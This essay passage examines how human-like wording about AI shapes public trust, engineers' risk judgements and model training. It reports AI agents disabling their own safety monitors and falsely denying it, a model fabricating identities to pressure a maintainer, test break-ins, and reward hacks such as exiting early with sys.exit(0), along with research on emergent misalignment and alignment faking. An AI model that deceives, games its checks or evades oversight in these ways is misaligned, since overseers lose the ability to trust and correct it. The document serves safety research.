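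An average near 50% can hide opposite preferences for different products. People preferred the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in the first of two studies they preferred the plain descriptions of drones. The product probably mattered more to people's trust than the type of human term did. The researchers described the recommendation systems and assistants with words about thinking in the first study and words about acting in the second, and people preferred the human-like descriptions of these products both times. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons, some of which would reach statistical significance by chance.

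The choice was hypothetical, and a person who says they trust a product may not follow its advice. A forced choice also hides how little people trusted either option. Several participants said they had picked the product that would do less damage if it failed, and one was happier to let AI transport goods than to let it transport people.

Some participants did not realise that the plain descriptions were about AI. The plain description of Cameron, an email assistant, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and one person wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal system because it "doesn't use neural networks", though the description had only left out the term. The plain wording was accurate, but these readers drew a false conclusion from it that the ordinary wording would have prevented. Inie and colleagues call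 this a significant risk.

### The public's own metaphors

Cheng and Niederhoffer's team collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like ___" and answered questions about trust. The most common comparisons were to a tool or a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. About 4% compared AI to a child, and one of them wrote that it "absorbs and learns from those around it". Some of the 2% who chose an animal described training as teaching a dog tricks with rewards. Another 3% compared AI to a teacher, which reverses the engineers' comparison of a model to a student.

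The share of metaphors that portrayed AI as human-like, measured with AnthroScore, rose by 34% over the period. Metaphors also came to portray AI as warmer but slightly less competent. People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted it. Adding their metaphors, and how warm, competent and human-like these made AI seem, raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

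This correlation can't show that metaphors create trust, because nobody was assigned a metaphor. Someone who already resents AI companies for using artists' work will naturally think of a thief, and someone whose chatbot has been useful may think of a friend. Experience could cause both the metaphor and the trust. Cheng and colleagues therefore write that metaphors "predict" trust. In statistics that word doesn't imply causation, but many readers will think it does. Still, the answers show which metaphors readers already have in mind when they meet a new one. When a journalist writes that a company is "raising" its model, some readers already picture a child, but many more picture a calculator or a brain.

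### Replacement terms

In 2026, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender published a guide to plainer wording whose title borrows McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics". They sort human terms for AI into eight categories: thinking, products of thinking such as skills, emotion, communication, agency, human roles, names and pronouns, and biology. Glessmer lists many of their replacements in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, a post on a blog about oceanography and teaching.

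| Common wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| chatbots are good at | chatbots are good for |
| prompt | text input |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

The last replacement, the only one here about training, is a clear improvement. "Consumes" suggests that the data is used up or that the model grows by eating, while the replacement describes what changes, though it leaves out the people who chose the data. "Good for" is also better than "good at" because it directs attention to the user's purpose and has no drawbacks.

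"Probabilistic automation" is harder to defend. Few readers will know what it means, and Inie's experiment showed that some people don't recognise AI under an unfamiliar description. "Automation" also suggests a machine that repeats a fixed task, which is a poor fit for a model that can write both programs and poems. A replacement term can easily convey a message too. Glessmer decides to write "AI products" instead of "AI tools" to remind readers that companies are selling them something. Her point is fair, but the new term is as much a choice of framing as the old one.

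The advice on agency works for a student who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay, but it fails when a system does something that nobody asked for. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a writer who followed the pattern of "the students used ChatGPT" would have to report, falsely, that engineers used Claude to break in. In this case it is accurate to make the model the subject, and "A model that Anthropic was testing broke into real systems" does so while still naming the company.

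In a January 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Bender and Inie argued for their approach partly by calling framing an "exceptionally powerful cognitive device". Their own experiment on 954 people offers little support for that claim, at least for trust in products. They also argue that descriptions should be accurate, which doesn't depend on whether wording changes readers' opinions. A scientist should write "the model reflects bias" rather than "the model shows bias" if it is more accurate.

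### Calming fears about AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, has tested definitions and metaphors for AI on more people than any of the experiments above. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. According to the institute, this definition made people less likely to believe AI is developing consciousness. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over were "seemingly reassured".

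FrameWorks Institute's three survey experiments had 7,867 US adults, but the result about consciousness comes from what the institute calls preliminary testing. Its methods supplement describes a pilot survey of 250 people, who rated nine statements, including "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Everyone read some version of the pattern-finding definition, so there was no control group, and a change could come partly from answering the same questions twice. One of the two most effective definitions also stated that AI lacks consciousness, so people who read it and then doubted that AI can develop a consciousness may simply have been repeating that statement. Only 21% said that their understanding of AI had changed.

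In the three large surveys, people answered questions after reading either a short message or nothing. The first survey tested the definitions and asked about consciousness, but the institute's published graphs don't include results for the consciousness question. They show that two messages about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6% compared with reading nothing. One reduction was statistically significant and the other only marginally so.

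The institute also tested its own metaphors, including "echo". A message that AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by less than 2%, which was not statistically significant. A version with an added passage about powerful people controlling AI raised agreement by 6.5%, which was significant. Both versions used the same metaphor, so the claims about power probably caused most of the larger increase. A comparison with people who read nothing can't separate the effect of a metaphor from that of the argument around it. The third survey alone compared fourteen messages on several outcomes, so a few could look effective by chance.

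People heard that AI is not conscious and concluded that it would not take over. This finding comes from six focus groups of six people each and 100 short interviews in two rounds. Such conversations can show how people reason, which a survey can't, but not how common that reasoning is.

That reassurance has benefits. Someone who sees AI as an unstoppable outside force has little reason to support rules for it, but participants began to talk about AI as a technology people can control. Readers who know that people choose the data, the tests and the uses also know whom to hold responsible. However, the institute acknowledges that people who hear that AI merely processes data may think it objective and free of error.

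Plain wording that removes a false belief about consciousness can also remove a justified concern about behaviour if readers link the two, as some of these participants apparently did. The institute does not discuss this further drawback. AI's lack of consciousness doesn't mean it won't take over. Neither the one-number model that exploited a faulty test nor the drone in Hamilton's thought experiment needed any awareness to do what it did. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI mostly worry about what a capable system might do, and a system could seize resources or resist correction without any inner experience.

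Whether this is a drawback depends on the communicator's goal. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, lists the idea of AI as an autonomous threat to humanity among the "unproductive storylines" and advises against describing AI as if it had "intentions, motivations, or agency". The institute wants the public to think about bias and social justice, so by its own standard, moving existential fears to the background is a success. An organisation working on the control of advanced AI would judge the same result differently.

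This is more serious because the evidence is old. The institute dates its surveys from July 2022 to March 2023, before most people had used a chatbot and well before companies sold AI agents. (Its supplement also places them after focus groups held in August 2023, so one of the dates must be wrong.) One reassuring message in the surveys was that humans ultimately have to interpret AI's results and put them to use. That was true of most systems at the time, but the agents in Anthropic's research project acted on experimental results themselves.

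A writer could keep the benefit and avoid much of the harm by separating the two ideas, as in this example: "AI systems are computer programs, and there is no good evidence that they are conscious. They can still do things their developers did not intend." FrameWorks has not tested a message like this. It surveyed people on whether AI can think, feel emotions or manage without humans, but not on whether an AI system might do something its developers had forbidden.

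## Whether the metaphors distort engineers' view of risk

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having engineers read descriptions of the same training run that use different metaphors and then judge the risk of reward hacking. The closest recent study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), gave people briefing packets that varied in how anthropomorphic the wording was, followed by surveys and a short writing task. Its participants came from Prolific, a website for paid survey work, so they represent the public rather than people who train models. The other evidence is indirect, and some of the best of it comes from research on doctors.

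### Doctors, scientists and investors

In 1982 Barbara McNeil and three colleagues asked 424 physicians, along with patients and business students, to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the treatment and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 survived radiation, but only 22 were alive after five years. Some participants read these figures as survival rates and others as death rates. Among the physicians, 84% of those who read survival rates chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read death rates. The two versions contain the same information, so the wording must have changed some of the answers.

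People who know a subject well can therefore still be swayed by wording. The result applies best to a manager who approves a model from a one-page summary, because McNeil's physicians also had only a summary, whereas an engineer can inspect the scoring program. Training metaphors also differ from death rates because they can add a claim to the figures. "The model learned to repair programs" goes beyond the pass rate, and an engineer who believes it may be sensibly trusting a colleague who has seen more of the run.

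Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) tested chemists, geoscientists and physicists from leading American universities on statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", which explain a natural fact by a purpose it doesn't have. Scientists who had about three seconds to answer accepted roughly twice as many such statements as scientists who could take their time. The hurried scientists stayed accurate on control statements, so they weren't answering at random. The scientists did better than undergraduates but no better than scholars in the humanities.

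"The model exits early in order to get the reward" has the same form as the sentence about trees producing oxygen for animals. An engineer with a free afternoon and a full set of logs is like the unhurried scientists, while one clearing a queue of alerts is like the hurried ones. Trees never produce oxygen for the sake of animals, but the late version of o3 did adjust its behaviour to what it expected its grader to reward. Because explaining a model's behaviour by its purpose is sometimes correct, a test of engineers would have to use cases where somebody has checked whether that explanation is true.

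In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice and rate how risky it would be to follow. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture, name ("David" or a code number) and writing style. These changes explained less than 2% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed to people, and had no reliable direct effect on how much they trusted it.

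The other results are correlations, based on how human each person happened to find the chatbot. The table gives the change in rated risk, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point increase in perceived human-likeness.

| | Low knowledge of finance | High knowledge of finance |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust in the chatbot's competence | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Directly | +0.04 (could be zero) | +0.16 |
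| Sum of the two | −0.05 | +0.10 |

People who knew little about finance saw slightly less risk in advice from a chatbot that seemed human, and people who knew more saw slightly more. If engineers were like the second group, human terms would make them warier. But this is weak evidence, because the effect was only a tenth of a point and the difference between the groups in the direct effect was not statistically significant in the main regression. Participants also rated their own knowledge with a single question, which was about finance rather than chatbots, and they could not look at how the program had arrived at its advice.

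*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the risks, repeats McDermott's complaint that experts' own wording begs the question. The complaint fairly describes how experts write, but determining whether they also misjudge a training run requires evidence.

### Research choices

A metaphor could also distort judgement by limiting what engineers think to try. Ibrahim and Cheng, whose counts of human terms appeared earlier, focus less on the terms than on five assumptions they find behind them. The last column below gives an assessment of whether a metaphor caused the usual practice or only accompanied it.

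| Stage | Assumption | Alternative they propose | Did a metaphor cause the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Reading raw bytes, reasoning without words | Doubtful for text-cutting, likely for written reasoning |
| Alignment | Models should reason about human values | Rules for each role, control theory | Probably, in part |
| Evaluation | Tests made for people suit models | Tests built around models' own weak points | Unclear, since human exams are also cheap and ready to use |
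| Understanding behaviour | Human-like behaviour has human-like intentions behind it | Treating the behaviour as role-play | Unknown |
| User interaction | Using a model is like talking to a person | Structured forms and guided inputs | Doubtful, since prompts began as a debugging tool for engineers |

The claim that developers cut text into word-like pieces because these look natural to people is weaker than it seems. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. The resulting pieces often look like words because words are frequent. Developers also had an engineering reason to like this method, since longer pieces mean fewer steps for the same text. There is little sign that they chose it because of a comparison with human readers.

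Written reasoning is a better case, because the comparison with people did help to produce it. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite findings that fit the comparison badly, including one in which examples made of random tokens helped as much as examples of proper reasoning. Shibo Hao and colleagues skip the words and feed the model's last internal state back in as its next input. So researchers probably tried written reasoning because of the metaphor and kept it because of test results, and it may work for reasons other than those the metaphor implies.

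Written reasoning is also worth keeping because investigators can read it, whether or not it resembles human thinking. An engineer who dropped it as a human-centred habit might gain some speed but lose a main source of evidence about reward hacking, so the less human-like option could be more dangerous in this case.

To align models, developers score answers by human preferences or train on statements of character, such as Anthropic's "I have a deep commitment to being good". Ibrahim and Cheng object that this adds human-like patterns nobody asked for, such as expressions of empathy when a user needs a correct answer. They prefer detailed rules for each role a system plays, or methods from control engineering, which keep a machine's output within set bounds. They also cite work by John Hewitt and colleagues in which methods that never instruct the model, as one would a person, did as well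 on various tasks as methods that do.

A metaphor probably had some effect here, because developers say it did. Amanda Askell's case against training for total deference, for example, began with a comparison to a person. There were other causes too. Customers want answers that people prefer, and a model trained on human writing can already use words like "honest", which no set of limits on its output can replace.

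In the alignment case, suppose that developers train a model on text about having values, then test whether it is only pretending to accept new ones, and treat expressions of discomfort as a sign of pretence. The training may have produced those expressions. Ibrahim and Cheng do not claim that this has misled anyone, only that nobody can yet tell whether the discomfort indicates pretence or results from the training. They make a similar point about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. The word encourages engineers to prompt for independence or self-assertion, as if coaching a timid employee, instead of examining the training data. It would help to know how many engineers have done this.

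Good evidence that a metaphor caused a choice would be records of the options a team rejected and why, or a comparison of two teams that faced the same problem with different vocabularies. Ibrahim and Cheng offer neither, and didn't need to in a position paper. They establish that alternatives exist and get less attention.

The clearest example of a metaphor driving research is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which openly borrows from criminology. It argues that studies of reward hacking lack a theory of when and why it happens, and uses criminological theories as sources of hypotheses, "not as claims that machines are offenders". The borrowed theory fails if models don't hack more under the conditions in which criminologists expect people to offend, whereas an engineer who merely calls a model a cheat has made no testable prediction.

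### Words that carry an argument

Alex Turner's objection to "reward" is part of a wider complaint that much of the vocabulary of alignment research, including "goal", "agent" and "optimal", brings in conclusions nobody has argued for. For example, the discount rate in reinforcement learning is a number used in the training calculation, usually just below 1, that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A researcher who hears the term may assume that the finished model makes its own plans and cares less about the distant future, which is a separate claim and may be false.

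Turner estimates that he wasted about 3,000 hours on such "word games", and he thinks a good part of the case for expecting AI accidents depends on them. His estimate is some evidence, since he is an expert describing his own mistakes, but he made it in hindsight and could not find out what he would have believed with other words.

Some researchers reply that specialists learn to detach the terms from their everyday meanings. Brookings, a US think tank that criticises human terms for blurring accountability, grants that in early AI research an "agent" was just a system that selects actions to do well on some measure. But one person who tries to keep both meanings in mind while following an argument reported that it takes so much working memory that he basically can't do it when tired. Kelemen's hurried scientists had the same trouble. Detachment seems to be possible but prone to fail when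 people are tired or rushed.

Another reply is that Turner should criticise inferences and leave vocabulary alone. A researcher who says "expectation" to mean a weighted average doesn't want to have to justify the word every time. If a word has led someone to a bad conclusion, a critic can replace it with a description and show which step fails. For arguing with other people, this rule is hard to improve on, because it gives both sides something to check. It also avoids a problem with Turner's approach, where replacing "agency" with "trained by reinforcement learning" sounds precise but hides the fact that nobody has a good account of agency.

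Turner answers that he did look at inferences, since he talked to people who used the words and found that they made mistakes that mirrored them. However, his conversations can't show whether the words or the mistakes came first, because people who already think that a model wants its reward will talk that way.

The two sides have applied the replacement test to an argument that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, made in 2022. Cotra argued that a company which trained a very capable model on human feedback could end up with one that seizes control, because that would maximise its reward. Turner thinks the argument depends heavily on the word "reward". A defender says the argument still holds if "reward" is replaced throughout with "the thing that resulted in reinforcement".

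Cotra's argument still stands when "reinforcement" replaces "reward", but the new wording exposes a gap. Several things come before each reinforcement, including a finished task, a satisfied rater and a high number in a file, and readers now have to ask which of them the model will pursue. Cotra discussed this ambiguity and argued that seizing control would serve the model's goal under most readings, so her case doesn't depend on the double meaning of "reward". It does need a premise about what models learn to pursue, which the word "reward" makes easy to overlook. Experiments like the one on o3 can now test that premise.

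One critic of Turner added that a field succeeds through its best thinkers, so it matters little if most people are confused. That may be true of theory, but in safety work a single confused reviewer can approve the wrong model.

### The language of incident reports

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) argues that the name given to a failure suggests a remedy. If a model met its objective as written but missed the purpose, engineers rewrite the objective. That may not help if training combined several kinds of disapproval into one number, so that a false answer and a rude one lost the same points. Engineers may then have to change how they record the reward. The paper leaves open whether this second fault occurs in practice.

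Company reports on misbehaving models allow a rough check on whether names really steer remedies. These four descriptions come from 2026.

| Wording | Remedy it suggests | What a reader could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| "harness and operational failure" (Anthropic, July) | Repair the test set-up | The model's own conduct |
| "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" (Anthropic, September) | Change the training | The open internet connection |
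| "a severe form of dishonesty" (Anthropic, October) | Train for honesty, and discount what the model says about itself | The conditions of the test |
| "benign" over-persistence (OpenAI, October) | Tell agents more clearly when to stop | The chance that the model was avoiding oversight |

The first two describe the same events. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of the Claude break-ins. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the exercise, and attributed most of the fault to the harness, the software that runs a model through a test.

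In September Anthropic reassessed the three incidents, along with a fourth it had since found, and withdrew that account. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The company regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said it believed.

In the meantime, the researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited its context. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but continued much as before. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. This gives "recklessness" a meaning that others could test, much as Højmark and colleagues did for "belief".

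Another correction is more telling. The July post drew some comfort from an internal research model, the newest of the three, which had realised that its target was real and stopped on its own. When the researchers reran that model, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good ending may have been luck. A person who stops at the crucial moment has shown us something about their character. A single run of a model is one draw from many possible runs, and describing it as a decision makes it easy to forget the others. (The July post did warn against concluding much from three incidents.)

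This is the closest thing to a documented case of human terms misleading engineers about risk. The terms were "believed" and "realised", which describe a finished model rather than its training. The investigators caught the error themselves in under two months and blamed their hurry to publish, which again fits Kelemen's results. According to Anthropic, one set of its new automatic monitors would have made the same mistake and missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it took the model's written reasoning as evidence that nothing was real.

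However, the July wording did not determine the remedy. In both July and September, the company proposed to fix the test and the model, though its emphasis changed. The July post said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal and promised more training on it. The September assessment discussed reasoning and recklessness, but still concluded that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated test.

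The term "dishonesty" came a month later, for a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the case, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the phrase from it. The word is harsh but accurate, since a fake identity is meant to make someone believe something false. It is also useful, because an investigator who thinks of a model as dishonest will hesitate to repeat July's mistake of taking its explanations at face value.

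AISI (2026) describes the same event in plainer language. It defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Because this definition covers dishonesty, recklessness and honest misreading equally well, it implies no particular remedy.

In October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor and then "falsely claimed" that it had not, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and that it had no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*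 (2026), it was unclear whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already used this vocabulary in July, when it explained that long-running models are persistent and so have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Persistence is a virtue in an employee, and an employee with too much of it needs clearer limits. That comparison doesn't fit an agent that misapplied an instruction about messages, and it fits a false denial even less. "Benign" is an even odder word to use because it describes a motive, and a security team that receives no alerts knows equally little whatever the motive was.

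Despite its gentle wording, OpenAI also planned for the less benign explanation. It said it would make monitoring harder to disable, which helps under either explanation, and would build tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, which are worth building only if the less benign explanation might be right. A reader at another company who remembered only the word "benign" might take fewer precautions. A reader of TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), whose full headline says that the agents "lied about it", might assume an intention that OpenAI had not established. Either reader would do well to compare agents' reports with the logs.

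"Dishonesty" and "over-persistence" describe different events, and each word may fit its event, so the contrast does not show that one company is candid and the other evasive. Both companies also have interests at stake, since a mild word limits embarrassment and a severe one suits a company that cites such incidents as a reason to slow the whole field.

Researchers can also use a moral word for a model's behaviour and still look for the cause in its training. AISI reports that every model it analysed tried to "cheat" on its cybersecurity tests some of the time. It found no clear link between this behaviour and how capable the models were, and concluded from this that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour.

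### An experiment on engineers

A direct test is feasible, since researchers have already recruited experts and observed them designing reward functions under controlled conditions. The study should recruit 525 engineers who have trained or evaluated a language model with reinforcement learning in the past two years, and randomly assign each to one of three versions of a training report.

| Version | Sentence in the report |
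|---|---|
| Plain | After 400 updates, 90% of the repairs passed, up from 50%. |
| Teaching | After 400 lessons, the model had learned to repair programs and passed 90% of its exams, up from 50%. |
| Self-improvement | Over 400 rounds, the model taught itself to repair programs, raising its pass rate from 50% to 90%. |

The plain and metaphorical versions must have the same figures, length and description of the scoring program. If only the plain version mentioned the scoring program, its readers would do better simply because the text directed them to the fault.

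The report should describe a real training run of a small model in which the experimenters have planted a fault in the scoring program, so that it counts a skipped test as a pass. Prime Intellect, an AI company, showed the value of planting faults this way when it rewarded a model for using an arbitrary keyword, so that nobody could dispute whether an answer contained the hack. A skipped test is just as easy to verify. By the end of the run, the model skips many tests, and a corrected scoring program would pass, say, only 55% of its repairs.

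Each engineer reviews two runs, one with the fault and one without, described in the same wording and shown in random order. Without the fault-free run, a wording that made engineers suspicious of everything would look like an improvement.

The engineers first review the report alone for five minutes, estimate how many repairs would pass tests written by someone else, and decide whether to approve the model. They then get 40 minutes with the scoring code, the logs and a sample of outputs before answering again and writing down what they would fix. Graders who don't know which version an engineer read decide whether the answer identifies the fault. Software records which file each engineer opens first, so researchers don't have to guess where reading about a cheating student or a faulty test leads people to look. The questions should describe the behaviour and avoid the phrase "reward hacking",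 whose shifting meaning is the subject of *Confusion around the term reward hacking*.

The main outcome is the share of engineers who find the fault in the second step. If n engineers read each version and a share p of them find it, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 175 engineers per version and half of them finding the fault, the margin of error is 10 percentage points. If metaphors distort engineers' judgement, fewer engineers should find the fault after reading the teaching or self-improvement version. A difference close to zero would count against that claim, because it would rule out a shortfall of 15 points, a little less than the gap in the original experiment on crime. It would not rule out a small effect. If metaphors affect engineers only as much as an average metaphor affects ordinary readers, the gap would be about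 7 points, and detecting it reliably would require about 800 engineers per version.

The versions might also differ after the first step but agree after the second. The claim would then be false for engineers who inspect the run but true for anyone who approves a model from the summary.

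## How wording in training text changes the models themselves

Developers train language models on text. Pretraining text includes news, fiction and research about AI, and in the later stages most examples come with a prompt that describes the task. Different words produce different updates to the weights, so a description of AI can change a model even if no reader or engineer believes it.

### Misbehaviour that spread from hacking

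In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examines what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model information about a few ways to fool a coding verifier, such as exiting early with `sys.exit(0)`. In one version they trained the model on invented articles and papers containing this information, and in another they put it in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs where these tricks would work, and the model came to use them almost every time.

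The researchers then tested the model on matters other than passing coding tests. It sabotaged research on AI safety, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its answers to simple questions such as "What are your goals?", it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. The name comes from an earlier paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Amodei based his "bad person" remark on the Anthropic experiment.

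MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a sentence or two added to the prompt. Some versions forbade hacking or called it misaligned, while others called it acceptable or asked for it. One began "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that this would help the developers understand their tasks. Describing hacking as acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts. The tasks and the verifier stayed the same, so the differences between the resulting models came from how the prompt described hacking.

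The researchers propose that a model has learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so strengthening one strengthens the rest unless the prompt gives the act another meaning. Anthropic compared this to the party game Mafia, in which players have to lie, so a friend's lies during the game are not evidence of how honest the friend is. The comparison fits the results, but the researchers inferred the association from the model's behaviour and did not observe it inside the model.

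The remedy also does not stop the hacking, and the model learned to hack more often when it was asked outright for hacks. Anthropic therefore recommended milder wording, such as saying that the task is "just to make the grading script pass". This wording worked equally well against the wider misbehaviour, and the company has started using the method to train Claude.

### Asking for a fault in order to avoid it

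Researchers call the method inoculation prompting, and two teams had published tests of it a month earlier, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. In the simplest example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the model both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

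Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four faults, including flattery and abusive replies. For reward hacking, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights entirely on programs that passed the one test in the prompt but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the resulting model hacked less often and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning.

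Both teams think the request works by making the unwanted response less surprising to the model, which leaves less for training to change. A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this could happen. Let a be its general tendency to hack and b the effect of a sentence added to the prompt:

log-odds of a hack = a + b with the sentence, or a without it

Fine-tuning on a hack raises *a* by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability of the hack. If the sentence is present, *b* rises by the same amount, but only *a* matters once the sentence is removed. Suppose the model hacks 2% of the time unprompted and 90% of the time when asked, and training continues until it hacks 99% of the time with its training prompt.

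| Sentence added in training | Hacks before training, with the sentence | Hacks after training, without the sentence | The same, if training continues to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 99% | 99.9% |
| An irrelevant one | 2% | 59% | 82% |
| A request for hacks | 90% | 6% | 18% |

With the request, the model starts close to the training target, so training changes it little, and half of that change goes into b. The protection weakens as training continues (last column). Wichers and colleagues saw signs of the same weakening in two of their four settings, and suspect that longer training overrides the model's initial understanding of the request.

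In the invented example, even an irrelevant sentence absorbs some of the learning. In the real experiments, irrelevant sentences did much worse than requests, which suggests that their meaning matters. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who first trained a model to answer in capitals when its prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on such an invented association worked as inoculations only after this training, which had changed what they meant to the model but not their wording.

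Choosing the right words is difficult. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery with the sentence "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but the method lost much of its effect when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond". They suggest picking the request that best produces the fault before training. In four tests of this rule, the correlation between how well a request produced the fault and how well it prevented it ranged from 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation, to 0.90. In a fifth test the rule failed completely, because none of the requests made the untrained model hack. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem, possibly because models refuse harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

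Developers also have to know which fault they want to prevent, and a different prompt may still bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still trigger the wider misbehaviour, although that sentence was not in its training and doesn't ask for anything malicious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a paper on common remedies, is named after this danger. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts could therefore conclude too early that it is safe.

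### Attempts to repeat the result

Arun Jose and Julian Stastny repeated the main finding in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to hack to pass. In the runs where it learned to hack, it also scored worse on tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. With inoculation prompts, its scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

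A team at the UK's AI Security Institute had less success when it trained versions of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models usually learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The highest average misbehaviour rate across six tests was 6.4% in runs where the model learned about the hacks only from its prompt. The highest in any run was 14.8%, for a model that had also trained on documents about the hacks. When the team compared six prompts on the 7-billion-weight Olmo, misbehaviour on two of the tests was highest with the inoculation prompts.

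This is weak evidence against a general rule that calling hacking acceptable makes it harmless, because the team ran each prompt once and there was little misbehaviour to prevent. Single runs are unreliable here. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the same model began to misbehave several hundred updates apart in different runs, and in some runs it never did. Inoculation prompts in that study also led models to try giving risky advice earlier in training.

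### Correct answers with the wrong lesson

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Alex Turner, the critic of the word "reward", had a model answer coding problems with a prompt that encouraged hacking. They threw away every answer that contained a hack, removed the encouragement from the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the 146 examples that remained. The model still became more likely to hack, even though every training example had a correct outcome.

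The encouragement was still visible in the written reasoning. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. Fine-tuning made this reasoning more likely along with the honest answers. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whole attempts, so it can do the same. But the other half never mentioned a test, so there may be a less visible cause, perhaps something like subliminal learning.

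The experiment is almost inoculation prompting in reverse. Azarbal and colleagues later turned it round and called the method recontextualization.

| Experiment | Prompt when generating the answer | Prompt in training | Later hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | Encourages hacking | Neutral | More |
| Inoculation prompting | Neutral | Asks for hacking | Less |
| Recontextualization | Discourages hacking | Tolerates hacking | Less |

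When a model produces an answer under a permissive prompt and is then trained on that answer under a stricter one, it seems to learn to act partly as if the permissive prompt still applied. The answer's score doesn't reflect this, so a person who grades only final answers, as many verifiers do, would miss it.

### Documents about AI

Prompts describe a specific task, whereas most text about AI describes AI in general. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether general descriptions change a model. They had a model write two sets of invented documents, one of 150 million tokens that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and one of 92 million that described it as never doing so. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

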